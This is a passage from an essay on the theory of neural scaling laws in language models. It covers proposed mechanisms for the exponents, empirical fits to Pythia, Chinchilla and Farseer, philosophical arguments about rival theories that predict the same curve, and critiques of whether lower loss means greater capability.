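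The third mechanism concerns depth, the number of layers ℓ. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running representation of the token. If the layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, as they do when repeated measurements are averaged. The average squared error then falls as 1/ℓ, and so does the loss. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found signs of this in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the middle layers all changed the representation by similar small amounts, and successive changes were only weakly related. This weak relation counts against the main alternative, in which layers are steps along a smooth path. A fully trained network that followed such a path should have a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues acknowledge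 that they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would give 1/ℓ.

A follow-up study, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), traces the depth law to softmax too. Transformers also use softmax in attention, which determines how much each token draws on others. Peng and colleagues gave small models a task that required averaging the labels of the two most relevant examples. With softmax attention, the reducible loss fell as about 1/ℓ for every data distribution they tried, while extra layers hardly helped with linear attention. On an easier task, a single softmax layer was enough, and the linear model improved with depth at a rate that depended on the data. However, the design of the main softmax model makes its output an average of separate predictions by its layers, so the results show what averaging would do but not whether large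 language models average. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling when they made the model more realistic.

### One third for parameters and one sixth for compute

Liu and Gore add the three terms together:

L = L_0 + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where L_0 is the irreducible loss and the c's are coefficients. They expect the sum to hold only for large, well-trained models, where interactions between the terms should be small.

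A transformer has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. With N fixed, making the network 1 per cent wider means making it about 2 per cent shallower. This lowers the width term by 1 per cent of its value and raises the depth term by 2 per cent of its value. At the best shape the changes cancel, so

c_m/m = 2 · c_ℓ/ℓ

and the best ratio of width to depth, m/ℓ, is c_m/(2c_ℓ) at every size. Width and depth therefore grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). The parameter exponent of one third thus comes from two exponents of 1 and the fact that a network's size depends on width squared times depth.

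The loss above L_0 is now c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). Since C = 6ND and the exponents are equal, the best division of compute makes the two terms equal. The ratio of tokens to parameters is then constant, N and D both grow as C^(1/2), and

reducible loss ∝ (C^(1/2))^(−1/3) = C^(−1/6)

Halving the reducible loss takes 64 (2^6) times as much compute. In this theory, a better architecture or optimiser of the same general kind would lower the loss curve without making it steeper.

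### Tests on Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

Liu and Gore fitted these equations to three families of models with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values, then let the exponents vary to see which values fit the data best.

| Models | Left out of the fit | Exponent for | Theory | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | First one or two checkpoints of each model | Time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
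| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 runs | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| | | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| | | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 80 of 404 runs | Size | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| | | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The evidence for the time exponent is the strongest of the three. Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. When they fixed the exponent and subtracted the loss that each model was approaching, the curves for all eight models nearly coincided. The Pythia models provide much weaker evidence about width and depth. Liu and Gore dropped the two smallest models and estimated three constants from the other six, and they concede that the range of sizes is too narrow to be conclusive. Farseer's models provide no way to separate the effects of width and depth, because the two grow in exact proportion.

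The free exponents are close to the theoretical ones, but some differ by more than their standard errors. Farseer's exponent for size is about three standard errors too low, and Chinchilla's exponent for width is about two. The exponents also depend on which runs are included. Liu and Gore left out the ten Chinchilla runs with the least text, a cutoff they chose because it gave the smallest average standard error. In the earlier work on depth, Liu and colleagues left out the 40 runs with the highest losses and got 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The data exponent differs by 0.04 between the two fits, several times its stated error. Excluding poorly trained runs is reasonable because the theory does not cover them, but a cutoff chosen for a tight fit tends to favour whatever equation is being fitted.

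The test of the compute exponent adds little evidence, because Liu and Gore found the best losses for Chinchilla and Farseer by fitting curves that already assumed exponents of one third. With the compute exponent fixed at one sixth, the curve accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each set of losses.

If the exponents are fixed, the coefficients determine the best shape of a model and the best ratio of text to parameters. Shape matters little. For Chinchilla the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, so small errors in the coefficients produce larger errors in this number. Liu and Gore calculate 36 for Chinchilla from their fit with separate width and depth terms, but their fit to the same runs using only the number of parameters implies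 about 24. This uncertainty makes the coefficients hard to compare between families of models.

### Exponents that change with the text

Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks support Liu and Gore on one point, by showing that a power law in the loss does not require one in the data. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the random graph with one of similar size in which the number of links per point follows a power law, the data exponent fell only from 0.75 to 0.74.

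Other results are evidence against fixed exponents. On a random graph with 1,000 points and 5,000 links, the exponents were 0.67 for model size and 0.68 for data. On a graph with 50,000 points and 2 million links, they were 2.44 and 1.36.

Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified language in stages. They trained small transformers on web text and used them to generate artificial text, which was simpler when the generating model had fewer layers. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which generates each token from only the one before it, so its output is a random walk through the vocabulary. They then trained two-layer transformers on each kind of text.

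| Training text | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent falls by half as the text becomes more like real language, with most of the drop in the first stage. The data exponent falls modestly compared with the variation between fits, which is 0.05 to 0.09.

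These size exponents do not directly contradict Liu and Gore's one third, because every network had two layers and only the width varied. For such networks, if the loss falls as 1/m, the exponent for the number of parameters should lie between one half and one, depending on how many of the parameters are in the embeddings. But a single law for width should have given roughly the same exponent for all four kinds of text, because the architecture and vocabulary were the same. The text evidently affected the exponent as well as the coefficient.

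Liu and Gore could reply that their theory applies only when the probabilities to be learned are sharply peaked. The random walker chooses evenly among about 13 points, and bigram text is much less predictable than real text, with an estimated irreducible loss of 5.4 compared with 3.2. The networks might therefore enter the universality class only as the text approaches real language. The results for real text give this reply mixed support. The data exponent of 0.41 is within one standard deviation of one third. But another set of two-layer networks, trained on the same source of text with larger batches, a longer context and different rules for scaling the initial parameters and learning rates, had exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.51 for data. All these networks are small, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their exponents are sensitive to the range of runs in the fit.

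The reply could also make the hypothesis impossible to refute. If a universality class is simply a set of models with the same exponents, any model with different exponents belongs to another class. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to decide whether a model belongs to the class before they measure its exponents. They can do this by checking how peaked its predictions are, how much its features overlap and how similar its layers are. The work on superposition comes closest to this, because it states in advance that the data should start to affect the width exponent once p exceeds about 1.5.

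## What follows when rival theories yield the same curve?

Suppose researchers measured the data exponent for a family of language models and got exactly one third. Liu and Gore would attribute that value to the softmax function. Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills could give the same value, because a/(1 + a) is one third when a is one half. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory could too, since γ/(2β) is one third if, say, the text has γ = 0.6 and β = 0.9. The three theories disagree about why more text helps, and the measurement alone would not favour any of them.

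The physicist Pierre Duhem drew a general lesson from such cases in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Their argument from redundancy is that incompatible theories can imply the same observations and at most one of them is true, so implying the observations cannot prove that a theory is true. Even if scientists know only one theory that fits, there may be others nobody has thought of. Duhem concluded that the purpose of a theory is to summarise and classify experimental laws. Van Fraassen holds that scientists can accept and use a theory because it is right about what people can observe, without believing the rest of it.

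The argument shows that matching one curve can't prove a theory, but fits can still provide evidence, because theories that agree on one curve may disagree about another. For example, if the theory of skills gives a data exponent of one third, it must give a model-size exponent of one half, but the corrected Chinchilla value for model size is only 0.35.

### Several derivations, one cause

Cartwright accepts the argument from redundancy for theoretical laws but rejects it for causes. One of her examples is the light from excited atoms. Each line in an atom's spectrum covers a narrow band of frequencies, partly because the excited state is short-lived. If the state's average lifetime is T, the line is at least 1/(2πT) wide. For the yellow light of sodium, T is about 16 billionths of a second, so the width is about 10 million cycles per second, or a fifty-millionth of the light's frequency.

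A 1974 monograph by the physicist G. S. Agarwal set out several theoretical treatments of how an excited atom emits light. One method, from Victor Weisskopf and Eugene Wigner, follows the excited state and approximates its decay. Another treats the surrounding electromagnetic field as a huge reservoir and averages over it. Physicists use whichever treatment suits the problem and do not feel obliged to choose between them. But they accept only one account of what the atom does, which is that it drops to a lower energy and emits a photon.

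Cartwright illustrates the difference between causal explanations and theoretical derivations with a sick lemon tree. If a gardener blames the yellow leaves on water trapped in the bottom of the tub, the explanation is correct only if the water is there, which the gardener can check by drilling a hole. Accepting a causal explanation therefore means believing in the cause, whereas a physicist can accept a derivation as useful without believing its equations.

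Cartwright's example from physics is the radiometer that William Crookes invented in the 1870s, a small windmill in a glass bulb with most of the air removed. Its vanes are black on one side and white on the other, and they turn when light falls on them. The light pushes too weakly to turn them, so the remaining gas must be responsible. One explanation was that molecules rebound harder from the warmer black faces. James Clerk Maxwell argued instead that gas creeps around the edges of the vanes and drags them along. Cartwright favoured Maxwell's account and thought an experiment could settle the question.

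Wolfe, Larraza and Garcia (2015), in *A Horizontal Vane Radiometer*, later explained that two forces drive Crookes's device, one along the edges of the vanes and one on their faces near the edges. To isolate the first, they laid the vanes flat and made half of each surface black and half white. The temperature then varied along the surface but not through it, which removed the force on the faces. The vanes still turned, with the white half leading. *Radiometric Actuators for Spacecraft Attitude Control* (2017) adds that the thickness of the vanes determines which force dominates. Cartwright can still say that only one causal account is correct, but that account includes two causes that people had treated as rivals.

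The radiometer also exposes a weakness in Cartwright's position. People can invent several causal stories for one effect as easily as they can invent several theories. A causal explanation is correct only if the cause exists, but we need other evidence to establish which explanation is correct. She finds a model for such evidence in the work of the physicist Jean Perrin.

In the early twentieth century, Perrin collected thirteen ways of calculating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They drew on phenomena as different as the jiggling of small particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity, and the results agreed closely. Many philosophers treat this as an inference to the best explanation: the results agree because molecular theory is true. Cartwright thinks Perrin made a more limited inference, from concrete effects to their most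 probable cause. One calculation would have been enough if Perrin had been sure how molecules produced the effect it was based on. He was not always sure, but thirteen faulty calculations would be unlikely to agree by accident. On this reading, the agreement supports the existence of molecules and the adequacy of each calculation, but leaves open whether the general laws behind them are true.

### Which scaling theories compete?

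Several of the theories that start from data can coexist, much like the treatments of line broadening. Maloney and colleagues' theory of patterns and Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills both derive the power law from the same sum. Sharma and Kaplan's picture of a surface divided into regions looks different, but Bahri and colleagues show that data on a smooth surface can also have a power-law spectrum, with an exponent that depends on the surface's dimension. A theorist can use any of these pictures without claiming it is literally true. But Michaud and colleagues also propose that networks learn in discrete pieces, a causal claim that would be false if learning were gradual throughout.

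The theories of usable context and of softmax give different explanations of why more text lowers the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues hold that it does so mainly by revealing correlations between more distant tokens, while Liu and Gore hold that it does so mainly by giving the network more training steps in which to separate its scores. If a developer trains on the same text ten times, Liu and Gore's account implies that the extra steps should keep helping, provided the text is large and varied enough. They suggest that training may be limited by steps rather than data. On the account of Cagnetta and colleagues, the benefit should run out because rereading reveals no new distant correlations. The overfitting that Kim and colleagues saw with 200 million repeated tokens shows that distinct text matters at that scale, but not what matters in a single pass over trillions of tokens.

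Both causes could also operate, as in the radiometer. The earlier study of superposition provides an example, though for network width. Liu and colleagues could switch their small network between two mechanisms by changing its weight decay. At a weight decay of 0.1, the network stored only the common features, and the data determined the width exponent. At −1, which makes parameters grow instead of shrink, it stored nearly all the features, and the exponent usually stayed near 1.

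The theory of usable context does not compete with the width and depth laws, because it assumes a network large enough for size not to matter. The direct conflict is over the data exponent, which Cagnetta and colleagues predict to be 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, while Liu and Gore expect about one third for both.

### Do they describe the same training?

The numbers do not conflict so far, because they refer to different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their networks for at least eight passes over each training set, with settings tuned for the lowest loss, to test how good a model can get from a limited amount of text. Liu and colleagues derived the softmax exponent for training that never repeats text, where the limit is the number of steps.

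The theories still constrain each other, because a developer who is allowed many passes can stop after one. The best loss from repeated passes therefore cannot be higher than the loss from a single pass over the same text. Suppose the reducible loss fell as D^(−0.185) with repeated passes and as D^(−1/3) with one. If the single pass began with twice as much reducible loss, the two losses would be equal after about a hundredfold increase in text. Beyond that, the single pass would have the lower loss, which is impossible. So the two exponents cannot both hold indefinitely for the same text and the same kind of network.

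They also treat the irreducible loss differently. Liu and Gore subtract it, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the total loss. If the reducible loss falls with exponent b, the slope of the total loss at any point gives an apparent exponent of

b · (L − E) / L

where (L − E)/L is the reducible share of the loss. This can make a large difference. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six Pythia models with and without an irreducible loss, leaving it out nearly halved the exponent for model size.

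If b is one third, the formula gives an apparent exponent of 0.185 when 56 per cent of the loss is reducible, and 0.141 when 42 per cent is. Neither share is absurd for small training sets. The apparent exponent would then fall as the training sets grew, as it did on TinyStories, although the networks' limited context could also explain that decline. Subtracting the irreducible loss would also raise the fitted γ and the prediction based on it. Both theories may therefore imply an exponent close to one third for these texts, and the apparent conflict may come from the fitting.

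Liu and Gore suggest a different reconciliation. Early in training, a model's predictions are fairly flat and its exponent depends on the data; later they become sharply peaked and the exponent approaches one third. But the networks in the TinyStories experiments were not early in training, and simple children's stories are more predictable than most text, so the networks' predictions should be peaked. Also, if each cause added its own term to the loss, the term with the smaller exponent would shrink more slowly and eventually dominate, making the curve shallower. The curve would become steeper only if the early cause stopped mattering, and Liu and Gore don't explain why it would.

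### An experiment to separate them

A decisive experiment would change the statistics of the text and keep the training recipe fixed. Artificial languages suit this better than natural texts, which differ in many ways at once and have an unknown irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that researchers can already construct some artificial languages in which γ and β vary independently. Because the experimenters write the rules that generate the text, they can also calculate an ideal predictor's loss and subtract it, instead of estimating it from the same curve as the exponent.

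The experimenters might begin with two languages that have the same vocabulary and equally peaked next-token probabilities. In the first, γ is 0.3 and β is 0.9, so γ/(2β) is one sixth. In the second, both are 1, so γ/(2β) is one half. They would train one architecture on increasing amounts of each language, in a single pass, with the same optimiser and tuning procedure. The network and its maximum context length would have to be large enough not to limit the loss. Since the softmax theory concerns training time, they would also record the sum of the learning rates and keep it proportional to the amount of text.

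| Cause of the falling loss | Exponent, first language | Exponent, second language |
|---|---|---|
| Usable context only | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Softmax only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both, with losses that add | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The differences should be easy to detect. With a hundred times as much text, the reducible loss would fall by a factor of 2.2 at the lowest of these exponents, 4.6 at the middle one and 10 at the highest. The last row follows from the rule that the term that shrinks more slowly dominates, so it holds only once there is enough text to make the other term negligible.

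An exponent of one third for both languages would support Liu and Gore's theory. It would also count against Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, even for repeated training, because repeated passes cannot do worse than a single pass. If the exponents matched γ/(2β) in both languages, something other than softmax would be limiting the loss in such text. The mixed result would mean that each theory describes a real cause but is wrong about where it applies. If the exponents changed with the language but did not match γ/(2β), the data would matter for a reason missing from both theories.

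A second set of runs could reuse a fixed amount of text many times to test whether extra steps alone keep lowering the loss. A third could alter the supposed causes directly. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, scrambling every token beyond the usable context should leave the loss almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues propose that a network might avoid the peaked regime by choosing tokens through a hierarchy instead of from the whole vocabulary at once. If they are right, switching to a hierarchy should change the exponent on the same text.

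### The closest experiments so far

No one has run this experiment, but three studies have varied the data under a common training recipe. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated text from artificial grammars of increasing complexity and trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on it in a single pass. As the text became harder to compress, the fitted exponent for model size fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and the one for data fell from 1.31 to 0.14. Changes that large would rule out a universal exponent if the fits were sound, but four of the five listed fits have an impossible negative irreducible loss, including one of −1,693. The largest training sets also had only 100 million tokens, and Pandey used the same initial learning rate for every model.

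The evidence from programming languages involves larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models with the same architecture on seven languages, using up to 3.1 billion parameters and 64 billion tokens. Python had the largest exponents for both size and data, and Rust had notably smaller ones. This difference looks like an effect of the text, though errors in the fits could produce some of it. Python also had the highest irreducible loss and Rust one of the lowest, and a fit that sets the irreducible loss too high will usually make the exponents too large as well.

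The most careful of the three studies is by Barkeshli and colleagues, who trained their models in a single pass over the data. As they simplified natural language towards bigram text, the exponent for model size doubled, but the exponent for data stayed at about one half. Liu and Gore would expect a roughly stable data exponent, although they predict one third, but they would not expect the size exponent to change. In another test, Barkeshli and colleagues made a random walker strongly prefer some links to others, and the data exponent stayed at about 0.74.

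Usable context cannot be the only cause. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it, so a longer context does not help, yet the loss still fell as a power of the amount of text. The three studies can show whether exponents change with the data, but not whether the changes follow the formula, because none of them measured γ and β.

### Does the simulacrum account fit?

On Cartwright's simulacrum account, a theorist derives a phenomenological law from an imaginary system that obeys the theory exactly. These derivations fit that description well. Liu and colleagues use a one-layer network that receives random numbers instead of text. They also replace the Adam optimiser with smooth gradient descent, and acknowledge that they considered this acceptable mainly because the results agreed with experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues imagine a learner that uses every token within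 the usable context almost perfectly and ignores all the others. No language model is like either of these, but the power laws derived from them may still be true of language models.

One part of Cartwright's account does not apply to neural scaling. In her examples, the fundamental law itself is true only in the model. A real network follows its update rule exactly, and theorists depart from that rule to make the mathematics manageable. The scaling theories therefore give no support to her doubts about fundamental laws. The simplifications need testing, and researchers can do this by removing them one at a time.

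A realist would answer that an imaginary system can be inaccurate in most respects and still include the real cause. We can test this by putting the missing details back. Liu and colleagues added power-law structure to their data, then added extra layers, then switched to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each time, the loss fell with an exponent of about one third. This is good evidence that those details do not affect the exponent in small networks, but weaker evidence about language models, where the spread of the scores stopped growing while the loss continued to fall.

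The realist is also better placed here than Perrin was, because nobody in Perrin's time could look at a molecule. Researchers can read a network's scores, measure how much its features overlap, find out which tokens it uses, and change all three. So far, though, there is little of the agreement between independent measurements that Perrin relied on. The nearest example is Cagnetta and colleagues' β, since counting pairs of tokens and lining up the loss curves mostly give the same value for it. For superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a match in exponents does not identify the mechanism, and recommends testing whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes with width or with the statistics of the features.

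## Are the fits mere curve fitting or the field's most reliable knowledge?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared the discovery of scaling laws to finding "a new square in the periodic table". In *An AI rumor you won't want to miss* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes this remark and replies that the laws are merely empirical generalisations, which held while there was enough fresh data and compute.

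People who dismiss the fits as mere curve fitting may mean that nothing guarantees the curves will continue, that a lower loss does not make a model more capable, or that each improvement costs too much. These objections need different evidence, and one can accept some and reject others.

### Could the curves stop?

Marcus warned in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus, that the curves might not last. He contrasted scaling laws with universal laws like gravity and compared them to Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades before it slowed. Marcus (2025) quotes the passage in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*.

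Leading defenders of scaling agree with this description. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, called the word "law" a misnomer in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said "They're empirical regularities" and that he would bet on their continuing, but was not certain of it. In an earlier interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that researchers still had no satisfying explanation of why scaling works. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also said in 2024 that these are not physical laws. The two sides mostly agree that the fits lack an established mechanism, but disagree about how far to trust the curves without one.

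Amodei trusts the fits because of his experience. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he recalls a series of supposed obstacles: models would master syntax but not meaning, they would write sensible sentences but not paragraphs, the data would run out, and models could not reason. Each time, he says, either more scale solved the problem or researchers found a way around it. He admits he has "nothing but inductive inference" to go on.

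Anyone testing a scaling fit has to distinguish the two kinds of success, though an investor may not care about the difference. If a larger model overcomes an obstacle under the same training recipe, that is evidence that the curve continues. Success that requires a new method is evidence of the researchers' ingenuity, and the old curve may well have failed. Amodei mentions models whose improvement seemed to level off because of numerical instability, until engineers fixed the problem.

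The comparison with Moore's law also needs care because Moore's law describes what an industry achieved over time, which depended on what customers wanted and what manufacturers would pay for. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s largely because higher speeds used too much fuel, not because a law of aerodynamics failed. A scaling fit relates loss to parameters and tokens, not to dates, and it could be true even if nobody could afford the next model. A shortage of fresh text could therefore end the progress without making the fit false. The fit fails only if a developer has the resources, follows the recipe and gets a loss that differs from the forecast. Marcus is right that either could happen, but his remark about fresh data and compute concerns the supply of resources, not the accuracy of the curve.

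### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Marcus's 2022 essay also objected that predicting the words in a sentence is not the same as understanding it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a related objection by separating two hypotheses. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power of compute. They consider it easy to falsify, since loss might stop falling, but "empirically uninteresting", because people care about loss only for its supposed connection with ability. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider it important but unfalsifiable, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

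The usual argument linking lower loss to understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argues that to predict the next token really well, a model has to capture the reality that produced the text. For example, predicting the last line of a detective story may require working out who did it. This is plausible for rich text, but a falling loss curve does not establish it. Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in networks trained on random walks, where the only thing to learn is which point can follow which. A language model's abilities must depend on what is in its text, which cannot be inferred from the shape of the curve.

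Even when a lower loss reflects a relevant improvement, test scores can change unpredictably. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 1 per cent, with the rest going to text outside the options. A larger model gives the right answer 4 per cent and the wrong one 5 per cent. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 3.2 instead of 3.9, but it chooses the wrong answer. To forecast the score, researchers would have to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as that of the right one.

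Scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 study of arithmetic by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in which apparent jumps in the abilities of OpenAI's GPT models disappeared when the scoring gave credit for partly correct answers. They accept that this does not explain every report of a sudden new ability.

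Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) provide the most direct evidence on how often test scores follow loss, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Performance improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to follow or showed no trend.

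They also found that the loss depends on the text used to measure it. They compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. At a given loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama scored better, but at a given loss on computer code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 scored better. A developer who used the relation between loss and score to choose training data could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same models.

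Some of this irregularity came from the experiments. The reading-comprehension test BoolQ showed no trend in one study because the models had very similar losses, but it showed one in another study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues stress that their result concerns current practice, and that better methods may make scores more predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) reports one such method, which predicts accuracy directly from the training budget rather than from the loss. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, an equation with two constants accurately described the results for models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens.

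This result also answers part of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument. The claim that some new ability will appear at some scale is unfalsifiable, but researchers can make the strong hypothesis testable by replacing it with many specific claims, such as that a model with a given budget will score 70 per cent on a given test. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend something similar when they ask researchers to register their hypotheses in advance. It would still be unclear what the tests measure. Human scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, which is a reason to think that the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that language models' scores on IQ tests lack this pattern, so a given score may not indicate the same ability in a model as in a person.

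Their verdict that the loss claim is uninteresting is too harsh. As they explain, engineers use scaling laws to compare designs on small models and to choose a model's size and how much text to train it on. These decisions need only a rough connection between loss and usefulness. But the fits don't support forecasts about reasoning or scientific discovery, and anyone who cites them for that needs separate evidence.

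### Do the small exponents show poor returns?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, accept the fits and argue that they are bad news. If the error falls as the 0.1 power of some resource, reducing it to a tenth of its value takes

10^(1/0.1) = 10^10

times as much of that resource. With an exponent of 0.05, which is what Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, it takes 10^20 times as much. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples, has an exponent of one half and needs only 100 times as many samples, and scientists already regard that as expensive. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for most scientific work.

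The arithmetic is correct, but their formula has no irreducible loss. Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97 under the corrected constants, and a tenth of that would be far below the irreducible loss of 1.82. No amount of compute could achieve it, and failing to predict the unpredictable is not a defect in the model. The relevant target is the reducible loss. When a developer divides compute optimally, the corrected exponents for size and data give a compute exponent of

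a · b / (a + b) = 0.348 × 0.366 / (0.348 + 0.366) ≈ 0.18

and reducing the reducible loss to a tenth then takes 10^(1/0.18), or roughly 400,000 times as much compute. That is still a poor return, but it is smaller than 10^20 by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

Coveney and Succi also extend the fit much further than anyone has tested it. Their graph runs from 10^14 to 10^24 parameters, while the largest model in the 2020 study had 1.5 billion. Anyone who accepts Marcus's warning that the curves may not continue should be equally wary of this extrapolation, because the curve could bend downwards as well as upwards, or a new recipe could have a larger exponent.

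An exponent of 0.1 is also not low for a problem this hard. A standard way to approximate a function is to calculate it at the points of a grid. With N points in d dimensions, the error falls as N^(−p/d), where p is the method's order of accuracy, often 2. Coveney and Succi treat a text of 1,000 letters as a point in 1,000 dimensions, which gives a second-order grid method an exponent of only 0.002. To reach 0.1, a grid method would need an order of accuracy of 100, which they call "completely unimaginable". They count this in favour of language models, but say the returns are still too low in absolute terms.

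The weakest step in their argument is from loss to reliability. Coveney and Succi concede that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of the quality of a model's predictions, since the lowest possible loss may not be desirable and slightly wrong predictions of the next word often do no harm. The average can also hide large improvements. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether an answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 1 to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by only

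(4.61 − 0.11) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

although the model now usually gets the answer right. Chinchilla and Gopher may be a real example of this. The corrected fit puts their losses only 0.03 apart, yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. The exponents therefore imply that each further reduction in loss will be expensive, but not what that reduction will be worth.

Coveney and Succi suggest that the exponents are small because the nonlinear processing that allows a transformer to learn also produces distributions with many extreme values, and errors in such distributions shrink slowly as data grows. They add that large datasets inevitably contain many accidental correlations. They call the first idea a likely candidate but have not tested whether it gives the right exponents. They recommend that researchers value insight above purely empirical control. This is sensible if it means that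 researchers could use a theory to learn how to improve the exponent. It is less convincing as a reason to give up the fits, because researchers would use fits to find out whether the exponent had improved.

### What else is as reliable?

Defenders of the fits can say that few other claims about deep learning are as quantitative, as often tested or as widely used. Critics such as Lourie and colleagues accept much of this. They regard scaling laws for loss as well established and call scaling laws in general an invaluable tool for decisions about expensive models. Researchers have also used the fits to forecast the losses of some much larger models to within 1 per cent.

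Whether the fits are the field's most reliable knowledge depends on what else the field knows. Simon and colleagues describe several other regularities. In neural collapse, a network that sorts examples into categories ends training with its internal representations of each category tightly clustered and the cluster centres equally far apart. Under the linear scaling rule, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training almost unchanged. A third regularity relates the weights in a network's first layer to how sensitive its output is to each part of the input. They call this one heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate.

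Some of these regularities are better understood than the scaling fits. Theorists can explain neural collapse under certain conditions, and they can derive the threshold of 2/η at which sharpness levels off in plain gradient descent. That threshold is also more exact than any scaling exponent. But none of these regularities can be used to predict the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. For that purpose, scaling fits are probably the most reliable quantitative knowledge the field has, though they are not its most reliable knowledge about neural networks in general.

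Widespread use is limited evidence that a fit is reliable. Developers relied on the 2020 advice about model size for two years, although it was wrong. Using a fit tests it only if the developer records a forecast and then compares it with the result, and companies may not disclose forecasts that failed. The general reputation of scaling laws is therefore weak evidence for any one fit.

### Kepler's laws and Bode's formula

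Simon and colleagues add a historical argument. The laws of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Faraday, Ohm and others began as bare regularities, and scientists found the deeper principles only later. Because sciences often develop this way, Simon and colleagues expect deep learning to keep yielding empirical laws. This history is a good answer to anyone who thinks a regularity without a mechanism is not science.

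Past examples of bare regularities that became laws are a poor guide to whether a particular regularity will last, because they include only the successes. Suppose 100 bare regularities became established laws and 900 others that looked just as good at first failed. Every established law would have begun as a bare regularity, but a new regularity would have only a one in ten chance of becoming a law. Nobody knows the real numbers, since textbooks seldom record the failures.

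Marcus offers one failure as a joke. In a 2024 newsletter, he compares scaling laws to the rule among Star Trek fans that the even-numbered films are the good ones, which many of them gave up after the tenth. Bode's formula, Hempel and Oppenheim's example of a failed regularity, is a more serious case. It gives a planet's distance from the sun, in multiples of the earth's distance, as

0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

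with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. (Mercury gets 0.4 alone.) Astronomers knew of nothing at n = 3 or beyond Saturn, which is at n = 5, when they began to take the formula seriously.

| Body | Year of discovery | Distance from formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus (n = 6) | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres (n = 3) | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neptune (n = 7) | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

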